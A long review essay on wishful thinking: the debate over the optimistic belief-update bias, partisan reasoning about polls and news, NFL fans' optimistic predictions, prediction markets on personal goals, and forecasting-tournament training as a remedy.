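Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, objected to how the critics had tested pleasant events. Few reliable statistics exist for events such as eating at one's favourite restaurant, so the critics had made up the averages, and most were well below the midpoint of the 0 to 100 percent scale. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who guess at random and then move a random part of the way towards the average. With the critics' averages, the simulated people appeared optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones, as the real participants had.

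For their own experiment, Garrett and Sharot asked 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past month, and chose 54 events whose average rates centred on 50 percent. Another 142 people then did the task. Their estimates for unpleasant events moved 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. Their estimates for pleasant events moved 8.7 points after good news and 7.8 after bad news.

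These averages suggest that each side has found a real effect. Participants changed their estimates by about 2.5 points more after good news than after bad, and by about 1.6 points more when lowering them than when raising them. A general tendency to lower estimates can't explain why good news also had more effect than bad when it meant raising them.

Misclassification could still make people's updating look wishful. Suppose a man thinks he has a 60 percent chance of a pleasant surprise this month and that the average person has a 50 percent chance. He then learns that the average is 55 percent. This is good news, and he should raise his estimate, but the task records it as bad news because 55 is less than 60. If people tend to expect more pleasant events and fewer unpleasant ones for themselves than they expect for others, such errors will look like wishful updating for both kinds of event.

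Garrett and Sharot had tried to address this problem earlier, in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), by also asking participants to estimate the average risk. The bias about their own risks remained when the researchers used those estimates to classify news as good or bad. Participants also updated their estimates of the average asymmetrically, but their priors could account for that.

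In 2017 the two sides also disagreed about what people believe about themselves. Garrett and Sharot pointed out that the critics had simulated 52 Bayesians, nearly all of whom thought they were at lower risk than average. Among real participants, the likelihood ratio for what people knew about themselves averaged 1.12, close to 1, the value at which the artefact disappears. But that average is a poor guide, because ratios of ½ and 2 are equally strong in opposite directions and yet average 1.25. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that their participants put their own risks below average overall, even though the average ratio was above 1.

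A better method is to calculate the right response separately for each person and event. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, did this with 27 people and 80 misfortunes. Participants estimated the average risk and their own, saw a figure for the average, and then estimated their own risk again with all the earlier numbers still on the screen. The researchers secretly made up the figures so that participants would seem to have overestimated and underestimated the average risk by about the same amount.

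| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Change that Bayes's rule recommends | 11.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Actual change | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Actual change as a share of the recommended one | 68% | 54% |

In this experiment, correct updating would have produced a slightly larger response to bad news, so the artefact can't explain why people responded less to it. This is the best evidence in the exchange for a real bias. However, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux did not ask how sure people were of their estimates, and someone who is very sure of an estimate should revise it less. They argue that differences in certainty should balance out, because chance decided which misfortunes came with good news.

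The objection to the invented figures is harder to dismiss. These figures averaged 34 percent when the news was good and 59 percent when it was bad, and 60 percent of participants said that some figures seemed odd. If the inflated figures seemed odder than the lowered ones, participants had a good reason to give the bad news less weight.

### Events that nobody minds about

If the task shows an asymmetry for events that people neither want nor fear, wishes can't be the cause. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) reported three preregistered studies of neutral events with a total of 300 people. They found what looked like biased updating: people changed their estimates more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had thought. But the results varied across samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

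*There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) reanalysed the data and added a fourth experiment of 200 people that the critics had left out of their combined results. Three of the four supplementary analyses then fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 or 0.07), while the fourth still showed a clear asymmetry. In their main analysis, the critics had assumed that any asymmetry was equally strong in everyone, which makes a chance result look more reliable than it is. These criticisms are fair, but results so close to significance are weak evidence that there is no effect.

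Garrett and Sharot also ran a new study, which they did not preregister. A hundred people estimated the chances of 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. For the events that each person rated as neutral, the main analysis showed no difference between how much people raised their estimates and how much they lowered them. Garrett and Sharot also tried four other methods. One showed no difference, two showed a stronger response to learning that an event was more likely, and one showed a stronger response to learning that it was less likely.

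This counts against a general tendency to lower estimates, but it supports the critics' complaint that the answer depends on the analysis. The two sets of results are compatible, because the critics' averages centred on about 30 percent of a scale from 0 to 100, which leaves more room to guess too high than too low, while Garrett and Sharot returned to the narrower scale of 2011. The critics' results for neutral events therefore show that an unbalanced version of the task can produce a false bias, but not that the original version did. A balanced result for laundry detergent also doesn't rule out misclassification for cancer, since people have less reason to think they differ from others in how often they buy detergent than in their risk of cancer.

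### Excuses, lockdowns and depression

In *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating*, Kappes and Sharot (2018) tested whether people need time to think of excuses for dismissing bad news, as when a smoker who reads about lung cancer tells himself that his grandfather smoked and lived to 100. In one experiment, participants had to remember a string such as "fA72B6" while they looked at the average risk. They learned less, changing their estimates by 8.4 points instead of 10.2, but the gap between how much they learned from good and bad news was about the same. Showing the average for half a second instead of four seconds also reduced learning without reducing the gap. Having to remember the string only while giving their second estimates affected neither learning nor the gap.

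If the bias is real, people who look for excuses in their own thinking may find none. But a statistical artefact could also appear when people have no time to think. Kappes and Sharot adjusted for the size of people's errors, but they classified news as good or bad by comparing the average risk with each person's estimate of her own, so the misclassification problem remains.

The bias also seems to depend on circumstances. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid et al., 2025) compared 65 people tested in France during the pandemic with 58 tested before or after it. The bias disappeared during the first lockdown, was still weak in May 2021, and had returned by June 2022. During the pandemic, people responded less to good news and somewhat more to bad news, though the difference for bad news was not statistically significant. The bias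 also declined in 28 people who did the task both before and during the pandemic.

An artefact that was the same for everyone would not come and go like this. However, the pandemic also changed people's initial estimates and made them more confident in the averages they saw, and both can affect how much a Bayesian should revise their estimates. The decline remained when Khalid and colleagues adjusted for confidence and the size of errors, and when they classified the news by what people thought the average was. But the periods differed in many ways, so comparing them can't show that a change in wishes caused the decline.

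Depression may also remove the bias, so researchers often exclude people with depressive symptoms. Garrett and Sharot excluded 56 of 200 participants for this reason in 2017. Such exclusions probably make the average bias look larger than it is in the whole population. It would also be a mistake to use depressed people as a standard of realism. In March 2026 the journalist Eric Dolan, in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, reported on a study suggesting that people with depressive symptoms are too pessimistic about pleasant events in their future.

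### What would decide the matter

Researchers have found the basic pattern many times. The table gives the average change in estimates of unpleasant events.

| Experiment | People | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and Sharot, 2017 | 142 | 10.7 points | 6.6 points |
| Kuzmanovic and Rigoux | 27 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Kappes and Sharot, string during the news | 49 | 10.7 points | 7.9 points |
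| Kappes and Sharot, string during the second estimate | 56 | 11.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Kappes and Sharot, limited time | 52 | 12.0 points | 8.7 points |

It is also settled that a perfect Bayesian can produce such a gap between responses to good and bad news, and that unbalanced scales can create or exaggerate one. People may also respond too weakly to both kinds of news, as Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* likewise reports that this conservatism is widespread. It is still unclear whether wishes cause any of the gap. The comparison with Bayes's rule suggests that they do, but it used 27 people and invented statistics.

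All these experiments ask about misfortunes such as cancer, which nobody wants. A lower risk is therefore always good news, and researchers can't tell whether people respond to the direction of the change or to its appeal. A better experiment would randomly assign which answer people hope for. For example, researchers could ask people how common a harmless enzyme variant is and how likely they are to have it. They could then tell half of them that it raises the risk of a disease and the other half that it protects against the disease, and show everyone the same true figure for how common it is.

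Suppose people learn that the variant is rarer than most of them had thought, which is good news for those who fear it and bad news for those who want it. If both groups lower their estimates by 8 points, their wishes have made no difference. If the first group lowers them by 8 and the second by 5, their wishes are the likely cause of the difference, because both groups started with similar beliefs, used the same scale and saw the same number.

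The researchers should ask for estimates both before and after they explain what the variant does, since people's wishes might change their beliefs before any news arrives. They should also ask how sure people are, and agree with their critics in advance on a single analysis. At the end they could test everyone for the variant, which would show whose estimates were closer to the truth, and then explain that the variant is harmless.

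## Wishes and beliefs in politics, sport and forecasting

Voters and football fans often want an outcome far more than anyone wants a £10 prize, and an election or a match has a clear result. This makes politics and sport useful for studying how strong wishes affect beliefs, but researchers have less control because they can't assign people a party or team to support.

### Telling a wish from a prior

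Suppose a newspaper reports that violent crime has risen under the current president. A woman who supports him doubts the report, and a woman who opposes him believes it. Their wishes could explain the difference, but so could their prior beliefs.

Suppose the supporter is 80 percent sure that crime fell. She thinks the newspaper is equally likely to be good, with reports that are right 90 percent of the time, or worthless, with reports that are right half the time. Given her beliefs about crime, a good newspaper had a 26 percent chance of reporting a rise, and a worthless one had a 50 percent chance. After reading that crime rose, she should lower her confidence that the newspaper is good from 50 percent to 34 percent. If it had reported a fall, she should have raised her confidence to 60 percent. An opponent who is 80 percent sure that crime rose should raise her confidence to 60 percent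 after the same report, and would have had to lower it to 34 percent if the newspaper had reported a fall. Each woman trusts the newspaper more when it agrees with her, as Bayes's rule requires. Earlier wishful thinking may have shaped their priors, but their reactions to this report don't show whether it did.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard kinds of experiment often have this problem. In one, researchers describe the same methods as having led to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, which also changes how plausible the study seems. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile source, which also changes how much reason people have to trust it. Ditto (2019), defending a meta-analysis of experiments on political bias, replies that he and his colleagues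 chose studies that were least open to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople consider them demonstrations of bias. That shared judgment is weak evidence, since most people would probably say the same of the two newspaper readers.

### Hoping for one winner and expecting another

Before the 2016 US presidential election, many people wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, recruited 900 Americans, about half of them in this position, and kept 811 for the analysis. Participants said whether they wanted Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton to win, then moved a slider to show whom they expected to win and how sure they were. Next they read a randomly assigned summary of national polls, which suggested either that Trump would win or that Clinton would. The polls were close enough to make both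 summaries credible. Participants then moved the slider again. For a Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win, a summary favouring Clinton confirmed what she believed but was unwelcome.

People shifted their beliefs further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. They also shifted further when the polls contradicted their expectations, but this was probably because many had started near one end of the slider and had little room to become surer. Among the 370 who had started out less sure, the median shift was 3.1 points out of 100 after welcome polls and 0.7 after unwelcome ones. Whether the polls contradicted or confirmed their expectations made no significant difference, with medians of 2.0 and 1.8. Trump's supporters seemed more biased than Clinton's, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded people who had started out almost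 certain.

This design separates a wish from a prior about who will win, but not from a belief about whether the polls are biased. A Trump supporter who thinks pollsters lean towards Clinton has good reason to give more weight to a poll that favours Trump. The same explanation would work for Clinton's supporters only if they thought pollsters leaned towards Trump.

### Messages that tell a Bayesian nothing

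Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, dealt with both difficulties with the method used in the childhood leukaemia questions, where each message says whether the answer is higher or lower than the person's own guess. In one question, Thaler told participants that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked what it was in 2016. Someone convinced that crime had risen would already have guessed high, so neither message gave her evidence of whether it came from the source that was always right or the one that was always wrong.

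Yet the 897 participants who preferred one party trusted messages that suited it 9.1 percentage points more than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6. On average, they gave welcome messages about a 62 percent chance of being true and unwelcome ones 53 percent. That corresponds to a wish factor of about 1.2 in favour of a welcome message and a factor of the same size against an unwelcome one. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among strong partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A second experiment a year later confirmed the main results.

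Participants also trusted the false political messages 6 points more than the true ones. If a woman's guess is too high because she wants a high answer, the false source will tell her that the answer is even higher, which is what she wants to hear. The half of participants who could revise their guesses were more likely to follow messages that suited their party. They were also more likely to follow messages that led them away from the average guess than towards it. The messages could therefore polarize people's opinions even though they contained no information for a Bayesian.

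Thaler considers whether participants only wanted to show support for their party. If so, they would have slanted their first guess too, and would have had no reason to slant the second one further. It is harder to rule out that their first guesses were hasty and leaned against their party, so more thought alone would have moved them towards it. Participants did not spend longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't prove it wrong.

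### Ballot measures and headlines

Real political news rarely compares the truth with a reader's own guess, so Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, devised a test that works with ordinary arguments. A Bayesian's final belief doesn't depend on the order in which she learns things. But a reader's wish to agree with her party can affect how she reads the arguments about a measure only if she already knows that her party supports it.

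In one experiment, participants judged real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Learning that members of their own party supported a measure influenced how they would vote more than twice as much as reading an argument for it. The influence was no greater when they learned of this support before reading the argument, as one would expect if they simply trusted their party's judgment.

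The second experiment left out political parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, the measure's assigned advocates were about 7 percent more likely than its assigned opponents to intend to vote for it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Because the sides were assigned at random, different priors can't explain these differences. This suggests that Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who is hired to argue that box B holds the diamond, may well come to believe it.

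Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than partisanship alone. Their first result doesn't contradict Thaler's, because Thaler asked about facts that the parties had disputed for years. An endorsement learned about a minute earlier, on a measure that divides both parties, probably creates a much weaker wish.

In most research on political news, people rate how accurate headlines are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. In 31 samples, researchers compared headlines that suited a participant's politics with headlines that didn't. People were more sceptical of the unwelcome headlines,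 by 0.78 standard deviations, but their ability to tell true from false did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

The scepticism measure adds the drop in ratings of true headlines to the drop in ratings of false ones. A score of 0.78 therefore means that being unwelcome lowered a headline's rating by about 0.39 standard deviations on average, roughly a third of the usual gap between true and false news. A wish factor would have this kind of effect. If a reader would otherwise give a true headline a 60 percent chance of being accurate and a false one 30 percent, a wish factor of two thirds would lower these figures to 50 and 22 percent when the headlines were unwelcome. The odds of the true headline would still be three and a half times those of the false one.

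The meta-analysis can't show that wishes caused the scepticism, because a lower prior for claims that favour the other party would produce the same figures. It does show that people keep most of their ability to recognise false news despite their political loyalty. Thaler's participants couldn't use that ability, because the messages gave them nothing to judge except whether the answer was higher or lower.

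### A season of football

Football fans find out every week whether their predictions were right, so they have many chances to correct their optimism. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) had fans of the National Football League (NFL) predict games throughout the 17-week 2008 season. Participants could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and 386 of them completed at least 14 weeks. Their favourite teams won exactly half of their games on average, but in every week the fans predicted a win for their own team at least 60 percent of the time. They were as optimistic after four months as they had been after four weeks.

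The fans may still have learned something, because their predictions for their own team's games matched the results more closely as the season went on, while their predictions for other games did not. A fan can get better at telling which games her team is likely to win while still predicting too many wins. But the improvement appeared only in the fans' predictions of who would win, not in the margins they predicted.

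The researchers compared the fans' predictions with the point spread, the margin that professional bookmakers expect. When a team had a 30 percent chance of winning according to the spread, its own fans picked it about half the time. When the chance was 50 percent, they picked it about 70 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure doesn't measure how likely they thought a win was, because a fan who considers a game even is equally likely to be right whichever team she picks. But picking a team with a 30 percent chance makes a fan more likely to be wrong, so those picks suggest optimism, which also appeared in the margins the fans predicted.

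Fans aren't assigned their teams at random, and they may hear more good news about the teams they follow, which could explain some of their optimism. Adjusting for the team's strength, how much participants knew about it and how often they watched it reduced the bias only from 19 points to 16. A fan's optimism also rose in weeks when she wanted a win more. But she rated her desire after making her prediction, so expecting a win may have made her want it more.

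Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* reports a simpler demonstration by the psychologists Bradley Love, Łukasz Kopeć and Olivia Guest. Before a season with 256 games, fans' predictions for their own teams added up to more than 300 wins. Each game has at most one winner, so the fans as a group were too optimistic, whatever they knew about their own teams.

Fans might also predict a win out of loyalty without believing it. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) asked 770 fans to predict the winner of one game for a prize of $5 or $50. Roughly half judged a game involving their favourite team, and the rest judged a game between teams they felt neutral about. Picking a team with a 30 percent chance of winning instead of its opponent costs a fan $2 on average with the smaller prize and $20 with the larger one. Yet among fans judging their favourite team's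 game, 81 percent picked that team for $5 and 76 percent for $50, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had all picked the bookmakers' favourite, 54.5 percent would have picked their own team.

The researchers then looked only at the 313 participants who seemed to believe their predictions. These people gave their chosen team a better than even chance, expected to be surprised if it lost, described themselves as extremely motivated to be accurate, and said they genuinely believed it would win. Fans of weaker teams were still much less likely than neutral participants to pick the stronger team; their odds of doing so were about a quarter as high. Some fans probably answered out of loyalty, but this can't account for most of the optimism unless fans also gave false answers to the follow-up questions.

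### Other people's goals

Unlike fans watching a game, people who set themselves goals largely control the outcome. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, anyone can ask a question such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?" Other users bet on the answer, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability of a yes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 questions that 1,660 people had asked about their own futures. The final prices implied that 49.4 percent would end in a yes, but only 45.0 percent did. For questions about outside events, the prices were only 0.9 percentage points too high. For personal questions whose final price was between 20 and 80 percent, the prices were 9.4 points too high.

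Nearly all these markets opened at 50 percent. On the first day, observers lowered the price in markets on outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the price in markets on people's goals by only 0.8 points. In the 294 markets on things the person would not want, such as falling ill, they lowered the price by 6.4 points, and those markets ended up close to calibrated.

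Strangers seem to have been hoping on the person's behalf, but they may instead have put too much weight on the person's intentions. A stranger who bets on whether a man will run every day this week, for example, may know little except that he intends to. Markets about illness can't show which explanation is right, because hoping that someone stays well and knowing that illness is uncommon both lower the price. Observers who had dealt with the person before, and might be expected to care more, picked the winning side as often as strangers did. Chen and colleagues leave the question open. They did not register their analyses in advance, and they treat the comparison with unwanted outcomes as exploratory.

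Much of the correction came from the people themselves, whose trades supplied 38 percent of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9 percent for people who asked about outside events. Nearly half of the 38 percent came on the last day, when the person presumably knew whether the thesis was finished.

### Forecasters who do better

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and wars, and the organisers graded them using the Brier score. The forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's study of belief movement came from this project.

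Forecasting tournaments make it harder to protect a favourite theory. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10 to 90 percent, and that forecasters who turn out wrong can say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A forecast that an event has an 80 percent chance of happening by 31 December leaves little room for either excuse.

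Some randomly chosen volunteers received less than an hour of training. According to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, the training covered how to think about probabilities, where to find them, how to average professional forecasts, and common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that training improved accuracy, as measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years. Moore, Swift and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017) that forecasters were only slightly overconfident on average and that training reduced their overconfidence.

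These gains may not have come from resisting wishes. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarises a 2021 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues that divided forecasting errors into systematic bias, lack of information and noise (random variation between judgments). Most known improvements, including the small one from training, work mainly by reducing noise. Teamwork reduced noise more, and it also reduced bias in forecasts made long in advance. But bias here means giving events too high or too low a probability overall, whether or not the forecaster wants them to happen. Many volunteers probably had no strong hopes about most of the questions, so their success doesn't show how they would judge their own party's chances.

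*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 400,000 forecasts from four years of the tournament. Accurate forecasters tended to change their probabilities often and by small amounts. Those who were more inclined to change a forecast than to confirm it also improved more over time. Atanasov (2021) presents frequent, small changes as a way to balance the dangers of changing too much and too little, and quotes examples of both. Naive poll-watchers changed their predictions too sharply, while traders in prediction markets before the Brexit referendum stuck too closely to their initial views.

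Most daily news is weak evidence, so a forecaster who follows it closely and weighs it correctly will usually revise her forecasts by small amounts. But making small revisions doesn't necessarily make a forecaster accurate. In Scientific American, the researchers report that volunteers who received the training made smaller, more frequent revisions than the control group and were more accurate, but the training could have produced the two effects separately. A wishful forecaster can also make small, frequent revisions, each going a little too far toward the outcome she hopes for.

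### Which remedies act on wishes

There is only weak evidence that paying people for accuracy reduces wishful thinking. In Simmons and Massey's experiment, a prize ten times larger reduced the share of fans who picked their own team by 5 percentage points. With about 200 fans in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 13 points, and even 13 would be only about half of the excess. The laboratory experiments on threats suggested that money helps when it makes people examine the evidence more carefully, so it may do little for fans who already know both teams well.

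Considering the opposite is more promising. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Participants asked to be as objective as possible still rated the study that agreed with them more highly, and their views became more extreme. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and they showed neither effect.

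This exercise applies Yudkowsky's virtue of evenness. The plain instruction failed, which suggests that wanting to be fair is not enough. But the participants both believed their side was right and wanted it to be, so the experiment can't show whether the exercise corrected for the belief or the wish. People can also take the exercise too far. The newspaper reader who was 80 percent sure that crime had fallen was right to trust a report of a rise less than a report of a fall. She should judge the method by the same standard in both cases, but she doesn't have to find the two results equally believable.

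Later trials have mostly dealt with other errors. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that one session with a training video or computer game reduced several biases, including confirmation bias, for at least two months. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested such training on 290 graduate students, whose timetables determined whether they took it before or after an unannounced business case. Those trained first were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the case's initial hypothesis. That is impressive for a single session, but the students had no personal reason to want the hypothesis to be true.

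General reasoning ability might help too. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after new information with those calculated using Bayes's rule, and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the calculated answer. It found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias, which some researchers have worried about because clever people might be better at defending what they want to believe. However, the study measured how analytic people already were and did not try to make them more so.

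Forecasts can be corrected afterwards without anyone having to think differently. Chen and colleagues used older Manifold markets to estimate how much to lower the prices in later markets on whether people would reach their goals. This improved the Brier score of the later forecasts by only 1.5 percent, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The prices were too high on average, but their main weakness was that they didn't separate the goals people would reach from the ones they wouldn't.

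An individual could make a similar correction from her own record if she separates outcomes she wants from those she doesn't care about. A fan who predicts a win for her own team in 12 games out of 17, sees it win 8 or 9, and makes no such error about other teams has good evidence that her wishes affect her predictions. The fans in the 2008 study saw every result, but nobody gave them this comparison. Massey and colleagues acknowledge that more explicit feedback might have reduced the fans' optimism. Researchers could test this by showing the comparison to half of a group of fans every week and checking whether they became less optimistic than the others.
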